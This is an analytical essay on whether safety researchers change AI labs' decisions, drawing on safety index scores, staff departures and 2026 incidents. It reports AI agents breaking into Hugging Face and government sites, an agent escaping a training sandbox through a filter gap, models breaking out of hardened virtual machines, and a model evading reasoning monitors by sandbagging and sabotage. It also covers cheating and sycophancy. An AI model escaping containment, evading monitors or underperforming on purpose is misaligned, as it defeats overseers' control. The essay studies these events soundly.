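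AISI, an outsider, found the problem with Mythos 5, but only because it could test the model with its usual safeguards off, which presumably required Anthropic's cooperation. A lab that never allowed such tests would have avoided such a report.

Detection is thus a good explanation for the many minor incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a poor one for the most serious. The breach counts against the claim that having many safety researchers is enough to keep a lab's systems under control. It is weaker evidence on whether OpenAI would have been worse off without them. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient security controls and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. Many security experts thought that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. If so, adding security engineers might have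 helped more than adding alignment researchers, and only some counts of safety researchers include security engineers.

Having fewer safety researchers does not protect a company from incidents either. Brangham and Norris, in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, reported that Meta, which has far fewer safety researchers than OpenAI or Anthropic, had similar incidents with its own agents. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs. A clean incident record for xAI would therefore more likely be due to limited searching, limited disclosure or fewer risky uses than to good behavior by the model.

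An incident count is most informative when the lab also says how much it searched. Anthropic's September report gives both numbers, with four serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts. But they don't show how often incidents happen in risky situations, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and without it Claude had little chance to break into anything. A fair comparison would require each lab to report how many times its agents could have caused harm, and to let an outsider check how many incidents its search missed.

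## Do safety practices change when safety researchers join or leave?

The evidence from three labs is mixed. OpenAI's score in the AI Safety Index rose after about half of its long-term safety staff left in 2024. Meta's score rose after it set up a new safety team, but Meta also weakened its promise to stop developing dangerous models. xAI's score fell after senior safety staff left, but xAI had loosened its rules months before their departure.

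Even so, studying a lab as safety researchers join or leave is a better test than comparing different labs at one point in time. Anthropic and xAI differ in their founders, products and money as well as in how many safety researchers they have. A lab is mostly the same company before and after a team leaves, so it is easier to connect a change in its practices with the change in staff. Other labs can serve as a comparison group, since a new law or a stricter grading panel would affect them too. But we need a measurement of the lab's practices from before the staff moved, and dates showing that the staff moved before the practices changed.

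### Four sets of scores

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI safety index: the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Six labs appear in all four.

| Evidence up to | Nov 2024 | June 2025 | Nov 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
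| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The first two columns are the hardest to compare. After the first edition, the Future of Life Institute dropped indicators such as carbon offsets and added others, such as how a lab monitors its models internally. The last two editions share 35 indicators, and the newest adds serious incidents and military use. The review panel also changed, and only four reviewers served on it for all four editions. Z.ai's score fell by 0.49 and then rose by 0.50 within a year, which is probably too fast for staffing to be the cause. A change of a few tenths of a point in another lab's score therefore doesn't mean much without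 supporting evidence.

### OpenAI after the Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team evidently faced shortages despite the promise, but that doesn't prove OpenAI broke it, because the computing power was to be spent over four years.

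More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work), about 16 remained in August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his estimate leaves out people who work on the safety of current models. Some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

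Those losses were much heavier than normal turnover. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found in its 2025 State of Talent report that 67% of OpenAI's new employees were still there after two years. At a steady rate, a group of 30 would lose about 18% a year (1 − √0.67), or five or six people, while Kokotajlo counted about 14 departures within months.

Some of them went to Anthropic, including Leike, who joined within weeks, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who followed in August. The gap between the two labs' index scores was 0.81 points in the first edition, then narrowed to 0.54 and 0.36 before rising slightly to 0.38. If safety researchers make a lab safer, moves like these should have widened the gap, because OpenAI lost the researchers Anthropic gained.

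This is evidence against the hypothesis, but it is weak because there is no score from before the departures. The Future of Life Institute started collecting evidence on May 14, 2024, the week Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI's first score might already reflect any damage from the departures, and the later rise might be a recovery. The grades in each domain show more clearly what improved.

| OpenAI's grades | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
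| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | C | C | B | C+ |
| Current harms | D+ | B | C- | C |
| Safety frameworks | D- | C | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D- | F | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | C- | C+ | C |
| Information sharing | D- | B | B | B- |

Roughly half of OpenAI's 0.78-point gain between the first two editions came from information sharing. OpenAI had refused to take part in 2024, but the penalty was one grade step in one domain, worth at most 0.07 points overall, so most of the gain must have another cause. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) credits greater transparency, a published whistleblowing policy and OpenAI's answers to the survey. A company can make all three changes with a depleted research team. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI published the policy only after media reports had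 exposed its restrictions on criticising the company.

OpenAI's grade for existential safety, a domain that counts published safety research, moved the other way. It fell from D- to F in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute also advised the company to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". The drop is consistent with the departures having done harm, but the panel had probably also become stricter. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each dropped one grade step too, from D+ to D and from D to D-, even though Anthropic had been gaining researchers.

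The Foundation Model Transparency Index does have a score from before the departures. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second-to-last (Stanford, 2025). OpenAI's drop fits the idea that losing safety researchers makes a lab less open. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a single year without comparable departures, and the 2025 edition used new criteria. The transparency index also measures a different kind of openness from the AI Safety Index, so OpenAI could fall in one while rising in the other.

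OpenAI's written rules became weaker after the departures, when its April 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' releases. Competition is a likelier cause than the loss of the Superalignment team, because it also affected Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind weakened its pledge two months before OpenAI did, and Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026, after hiring some of the people who had left OpenAI.

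Losing the Superalignment team might also take years to matter, because its job was to prepare for systems that didn't exist yet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, after the last index edition had closed, so even the score of 2.28 leaves out the company's worst incident. There is no good way to test whether the team would have prevented the breach if it had worked for two more years, because OpenAI had rebuilt much of its safety research by 2026, and its own alignment staff blamed the breach on a lack of security controls.

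In February 2026 OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team. OpenAI's score hardly changed between the editions before and after the closure, from 2.31 to 2.28, and Google DeepMind's fell slightly more. We can learn little about safety researchers from this, because the team seems to have done little technical alignment work despite its name. OpenAI described it as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission.

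### Meta's new team

Meta, by contrast, added safety researchers. TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (July 8, 2025) reported that Summer Yue (misspelled in the digest), a research executive from the data company Scale AI, was joining Meta's new superintelligence lab to work on alignment and safety. Yue is the contact for Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which a preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team wrote with Meta's AI security team.

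The index score barely changed at first, going from 1.06 just before Yue arrived to 1.10 four months later. It rose to 1.32 in the next edition, after Meta had released its Muse Spark model, revised its safety framework and started publishing safety reports. Meta said these reports would include the reasons for its release decisions and "where our evaluations fell short". The hire came before the documents, and the documents before the better score, which fits the hypothesis. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reports that Meta also hired three founders of the security company Virtue AI, but that was on June 25, about three weeks after the panel stopped collecting evidence, so they can't have contributed to the higher score.

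Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth makes its improvement look bigger than it was. Z.ai and xAI, which had been ahead of it, both lost points, so Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10. Its largest gain was in information sharing, where its grade rose from D- to D+. Part of that gain may have come from answering the survey in 2026, after skipping both 2025 editions. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-.

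The safety team was also only one of many changes. In the nine months before Muse Spark, Meta rebuilt the technology behind its models from the ground up, and in March 2026 it created another AI engineering organisation, as Fortune (2026) reported. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so Meta would have had to write some of these documents even without Yue's team. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because xAI's score fell over the same months.

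Meta released Muse Spark on April 8 but dated its safety report April 28, so users had the model for almost three weeks before the full account of its risks. In the same month, Meta dropped its promise to stop developing models that pose critical risks. The new team may have opposed this, or may have thought the old promise unrealistic. As Meta added safety researchers, its testing and disclosure improved, but its commitment to stop development weakened. This would make sense if safety researchers mainly influence their own work, such as tests and reports, while executives decide when to give up a product.

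### Which came first at xAI?

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would edit photos of real people to show them in bikinis or underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images from December 29 to January 8, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Shortly before this, three people in charge of safety or model behaviour had announced that they were leaving: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a team on post-training and reasoning safety; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour (Gold, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*).

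So the departures did come before the scandal. But Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, show that practice had been getting worse since the spring:

- xAI had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing data, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By summer 2025 it had changed that rule.
- One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone from the spring onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.
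- In June, a post on X about Grok's editing of women's photos got more than 27 million views.
- Three senior staff announced their departures in early December, the month in which xAI built its editing tools into X and gave every user access to them.

The loosening started about half a year before the three left, so their absence can't have caused it. Their departure may have made the December launch worse, since a new image tool reached all of X's users just as the people responsible for safety were leaving. People may also have left because they disliked what the company was doing. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* cites a former employee who said that many colleagues had become disillusioned with the sexual content and the lack of safety standards. Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work. Bloomberg's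 *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit in which an engineer, Devin Kim, alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. If that is true, xAI's attitude to safety was reducing its safety staff.

Musk may have caused both. Gold's sources said that at a meeting around the time of the three departures, he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator. Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images. More safety researchers would have helped only if Musk had listened to them or they had been able to block the launch.

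xAI then tightened its rules with even fewer safety staff than before. CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reported on January 14 that the company had restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers and that Grok seemed to have new safeguards. By then regulators in Europe, India and Malaysia were investigating. The new rules had gaps, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make some of the images. Still, public outrage and the threat of penalties achieved in about two weeks what internal warnings hadn't achieved in months. The scandal also led xAI to advertise new safety jobs, so in this case a change in practice came before the hiring. More senior people left all the same. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported in February that half of xAI's founding team had gone, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety.

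xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and its overall score dropped by 0.52. Most of the drop came from information sharing, where its grade went from a C to a D, and governance, where it went from a D to an F. The scandal's effect on the current harms score could account for less than 0.12 of the drop, because xAI already had an F in that domain in December 2025, before the scandal. An F means a score below 0.7, so even a fall to zero would have made little difference. xAI also failed to return the survey, which it had done for every earlier edition. Losing the people who could answer the questions may have made that harder, in which case the departures lowered the score partly because the survey was missing.

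### Where safety researchers go

Most of the systematic data on moves between labs cover all employees or all engineers, not just safety researchers. SignalFire found two-year retention of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic therefore attracts and keeps technical staff of all kinds. The reasons may include safety, pay, growth or the prospect of valuable shares, so a safety researcher who moves there isn't necessarily making a judgment about safety.

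Many people enter the field through training programmes that several labs share. One of the largest is MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors for about three months. The mentors have come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, non-profits and Britain's AISI. MATS reports that about four in five of its alumni still work on AI safety. Labs also run their own programmes, such as Anthropic's fellowship, whose fellows may later work elsewhere. So someone can learn to test a model for deception from an Anthropic researcher and then do the same work at a competitor.

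Shared training therefore makes labs look more alike, just as copying a neighbour's tests does. Suppose that one lab's safety researchers develop a test that improves its safety by 10 points on some scale, and that people they trained carry 60% of the benefit to a second lab. The difference between the labs is then:

10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 points

Someone comparing the two labs would conclude that the researchers added 4 points, although they had added 10 at the first lab and 6 at the second. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all recruit from this pool. A lab that hires hardly any of these people, such as xAI, would miss most of the benefit, so the gap between it and the other three would stay wide.

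The effect of departures is also hard to measure, because much of a researcher's work stays in use after they leave. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons keeps working after its designer resigns, and colleagues can keep running a test that someone else wrote. The loss appears only when a new kind of model needs a new filter or test. An index that comes out every six months or so could easily miss it. It is too soon to judge the effect of the resignations and dismissals of autumn 2026.

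Tracking particular methods from lab to lab would avoid some of these difficulties. Yue worked at Google DeepMind for six years before joining Scale AI and then Meta. If Meta began using Google DeepMind's existing tests soon after she arrived, and other labs without such a hire didn't, that would be fairly direct evidence that a safety researcher had changed a lab's practice. System cards list many of the tests, and staff pages and papers show who worked where, so outsiders could do much of this without the labs' help.

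## When have safety staff changed a decision?

The clearest case comes from OpenAI in August 2026. Staff tested how well an unreleased model, Astra, could hack, and the results triggered a written rule, so the company delayed the release and added safeguards. OpenAI also paused some training that summer, but probably before it had the test results and because its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

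Researchers also influenced their companies in 2026 by being hard to replace and by protesting in public. Both affected the companies' politics more than the way they built models, and some of the most influential people didn't work on safety.

### The tests of Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on experts' assessments and a few days of internal tests. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

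Later tests confirmed the rating. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

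The testers couldn't hold Astra back on their own. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. But the framework also requires adequate safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, so the leadership was bound by that rule once it accepted the test results. The August announcement doesn't name the people who ran the tests or those who made the decision.

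OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer. Some of it was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

| When | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| Right after the Hugging Face breach | Paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case |
| For two weeks after the breach | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
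| August 7 | Paused any Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements |
| August 18 | Announced the two-week pause and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

The tests may not have started the two-week pause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had committed under the framework to pausing development of a model that reached the threshold. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, however, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the breach to secure its systems. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the halt to July, and Astra's results came in August. If that date is right, the results may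 have prolonged the pause but can't have started it.

The tests better explain what OpenAI did from August 7. It paused some of the work on Astra, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and delayed the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. Astra came out 27 days after the announcement. At first, only a small group of testers was to get its most advanced hacking features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

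Astra was also better behaved than Sol in OpenAI's tests. It refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks, modelled on those in the Hugging Face breach, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

The delay doesn't explain all of this. OpenAI describes Astra's better alignment as the result of several long-running projects, and it had strengthened its hacking safeguards with every launch since February. Without the threshold, it would probably have released Astra somewhat earlier and given more people access to its full hacking ability. Outsiders can't tell how much earlier, because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date.

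OpenAI also released Astra despite tests that exposed a weakness in one of the company's main safeguards, though it disclosed the weakness. The safeguard is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stresses that Astra did this under instruction and breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall.

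### The second pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got onto the internet and reached a public chatbot service. The agent was practising web searches and should have seen only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that blocked outside addresses, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

OpenAI had a safety case for the training, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work was safe enough. It assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false when the agent got out. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

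This resembles the Astra decision, except that it followed an accident instead of a test. Staff had written down what had to be true for the run to be safe, which probably made it harder to argue afterwards that the escape didn't matter.

Public embarrassment may explain why OpenAI extended the pause from one run to all of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. But according to Condon, OpenAI decided to halt development on September 25, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. On that account, the pause of all runs lasted about six days. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

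The escape also showed that OpenAI's work during the first pause wasn't enough. In August, OpenAI had described new controls to isolate risky work from the internet, designed so that a single failure wouldn't let a model out. It restarted its large training run on August 28, and the agent got out 23 days later.

The rules that followed have lasted longer than either pause. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though the company called its guidelines early. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline environment that OpenAI had set its strongest models to attack. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain them), reach the internet by new paths,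 and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Without this testing, OpenAI might have learned about some of these weaknesses from another incident.

By November, OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access. It also required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

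The August rules were much slower, though the comparison is inexact because the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. An agent could therefore carry on for up to an hour after the monitors first detected a problem. But safety staff and their colleagues could apparently stop a run without first convincing the leadership, which safety staff can't do with a release.

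Safety staff also gained computing power. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. Two years earlier, the Superalignment team had struggled to get enough computing power.

### Anthropic's restriction and delay

Anthropic made two comparable decisions in 2026. It restricted the release of Mythos, and for security reasons it delayed a pretraining run (the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict text). Written rules explain these decisions less well than they explain OpenAI's. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally in February, and its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. If the company restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, it was either following its separate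 framework for meeting legal duties or using its own judgment.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said on August 14 that it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. Both labs have many safety researchers, so the number of researchers can't explain why the labs took opposite positions.

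Anthropic's position soon changed. By September 2, Fortune (2026) had reported recent training pauses at both companies, and Anthropic had arranged for METR to review its incidents. Its staff had also found the fourth of Claude's break-ins in August. This suggests that safety staff contributed to the change, since someone had to read the transcripts, but that the incidents themselves did too.

### Researchers who are hard to replace

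A company may listen to people it badly needs to keep, even if no written rule requires it to. Curi reported in October 2026 that pay packages for the most sought-after AI researchers had reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that ten researchers would each cost $100 million to replace, and that an unpopular decision makes each of them 3 percentage points more likely to leave. The expected cost to the company is:

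10 × 0.03 × $100 million = $30 million

Safety staff can influence a decision without threatening to resign if executives believe the decision would make departures even a little more likely.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a plan to give a further $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised the group. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill that would require independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers.

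A source close to the Trump administration also credited the researchers with influence, complaining that they had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The critic's view supports the researchers' account, which might otherwise be discounted because people tend to overstate their own influence. OpenAI disputed the critic's account, and a spokesperson said that there was a lot of debate inside the company but that its positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. Other sources told Curi that executives were also responding to a public backlash against AI, and that they had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

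The researchers probably had most influence over the donation, because they had criticised the group directly and Brockman could cancel it without affecting any product. OpenAI's support for the bills is harder to attribute to them. A company that expects regulation has its own reasons to support a bill it finds acceptable, so OpenAI might have backed something similar anyway, perhaps later. Supporting a bill is also a smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

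Staff also affected a business decision at Anthropic, where researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a clash with senior officials earlier in the year. But there are limits to what companies will accept. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

The researchers have most of this influence because their skill in building models is scarce, and Curi doesn't describe them as safety staff. Hiring many more safety researchers might therefore add little of this pressure, and a lab with few of them could still face a lot of it if its best engineers were worried about safety. Safety researchers may still matter indirectly, because they produce much of the evidence that worries their colleagues.

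### A petition and a resignation

After the Hugging Face breach, AI researchers and executives signed a public letter, known as "pacing the frontier", that called on the American government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. Curi reported that more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed it. According to Fortune, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

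Some people in the industry thought the letter directly caused the two companies' training pauses. That is doubtful for OpenAI, which had imposed its first restrictions immediately after the breach. The signatories also asked for a mechanism that would apply to everyone, so neither company had to pause alone to honour the letter. Amodei and Pachocki both signed it, so it can't have been simply a case of staff forcing executives to act.

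The letter did affect what OpenAI says it wants. At the August briefing on the pause, Pachocki talked about building tools to coordinate "this sort of pacing across labs and across countries". In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* listed "pacing the frontier" as one of three policy aims, though it left concrete proposals for later. In December the company proposed shared safety checks. The letter may have sped up these steps, but the executives who signed it presumably already wanted something similar.

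Jacob Coxon protested alone and gave up more to do it. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, so it is hard to argue that he did it for money.

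Coxon worked on pretraining, not on safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made the warning much more credible by publicly agreeing with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

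The resignation brought a surge of public attention, but there is no good evidence that it changed a decision at Anthropic. The company's training pause came before it. OpenAI's second pause came less than two weeks after the resignation, but the agent's escape explains that pause much better. Someone who resigns also gives up their influence inside the company, which could be considerable for a researcher as hard to replace as those in Curi's report. Hubinger kept his influence by staying, although it isn't clear that he changed a decision either.

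Axios reported on November 24 that some staff still doubted that unreleased models could be released safely. Such doubts can change a decision only if they reach the people making it and some rule or consequence makes those people act on them.

### Would the companies have acted anyway?

Incidents explain the timing of most of these decisions better than safety staff do. OpenAI had many safety researchers before July 2026, yet it monitored only what it considered its riskiest work. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Within weeks of the breach, it was requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that used tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, although its safety staff hadn't changed nearly that much. The commentator Roon, whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed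 the pauses in Fortune's report but hoped that next time the labs would act "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

The delay of Astra is the main exception. OpenAI knew what Astra could do because its staff and outside experts had tested it. Astra had no part in the breach, and no victim or journalist had reported its capabilities. The breach alone wouldn't have shown the leadership that Astra needed stronger safeguards than other models. But it had surely made them more cautious, and they might have read the same test results more leniently in June.

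Federal pressure is a weak explanation. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and the White House described the notice about Astra as voluntary. Members of Congress and outside experts were urging the labs to slow down, according to Condon, but they couldn't order them to. State law probably mattered more. California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its own framework, so ignoring Astra's test results could have been illegal. The law gives safety staff more power because their test results can create a legal duty for their employer.

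Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a commercial reason to release new models quickly but also to avoid another scandal. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Experts told Forlini that the computing costs of investigating the hack alone were probably between $4 million and $15 million, which is less than the donation Brockman cancelled. The two pauses lasted only about 25 days in total, even if the second is counted from September 20, and Astra reached customers less than four weeks after OpenAI raised the alarm.

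A company that cared only about profit might have accepted delays of that length to avoid a second breach. It would be much less likely to hold back a finished model for six months because of a test result if there had been no recent incident and a competitor was about to release something similar. None of the decisions in 2026 tested safety staff's influence as severely as that would.

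## When have safety staff failed to change a decision, and why?

Between 2022 and 2025, safety staff or testers at Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI failed to prevent at least six launches that they had reason to question. Most had misgivings or worrying examples but no test result that triggered a written rule, and no recent serious incident had alarmed the executives who made the decisions. In one case, the company never asked the safety board.

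### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve OpenAI's most powerful models before release. Late that year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing with a small number of users in India, without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed his account.

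According to Kokotajlo, the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. OpenAI's directors found out by chance. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Keach Hagey writes that an employee stopped one director in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which no executive had mentioned the breach. Microsoft released the new Bing in February 2023, and its chatbot soon threatened some users.

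In this case there was a written rule, but it failed because Microsoft already had the model and could switch it on without the safety board's approval.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to finish their tests for catastrophic risks in about a week, because OpenAI's leaders had already fixed the launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

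The staff objected to the schedule, not to any result. In the GPT-4o system card, published that August, OpenAI rated the model a medium risk because it was slightly more persuasive than the limit for low risk. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models, so a longer test would probably have led to the same decision. But the leaders didn't know that when they set the date. If the model had been more dangerous, a rushed test might have missed it, and the threshold wouldn't have stopped the release.

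Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI that same week. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point." He didn't mention GPT-4o, so his resignation isn't evidence of a dispute about this launch.

### An update that "felt" slightly off

OpenAI described the best-documented failure itself, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, partly by using a new training signal based on whether users had given an answer a thumbs-up. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger.

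Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update on April 28, after users complained.

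OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for flattery, though the problem was well known and Anthropic researchers had published a detailed study of it in 2023. Nobody had turned that research into a number OpenAI could weigh against the user ratings. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the other measurements looked good.

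The testers who raised the concern may not have been safety researchers, strictly speaking, and flattery is much less dangerous than helping someone build a weapon. But safety researchers who suspect that a model is hiding its aims could easily be in the same position, with a strong impression and no agreed way to measure it.

### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google had a similar case in March 2023, when it was preparing its chatbot Bard to compete with ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that two reviewers recommended against the release because Bard gave inaccurate and dangerous answers. Jen Gennai, who ran the group that reviewed Google's AI products, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Google said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added other risks. Senior leaders then approved Bard as a limited experiment, and Google released it that month.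 The reviewers had specific evidence, but Google had no rule for how many dangerous answers should block a release.

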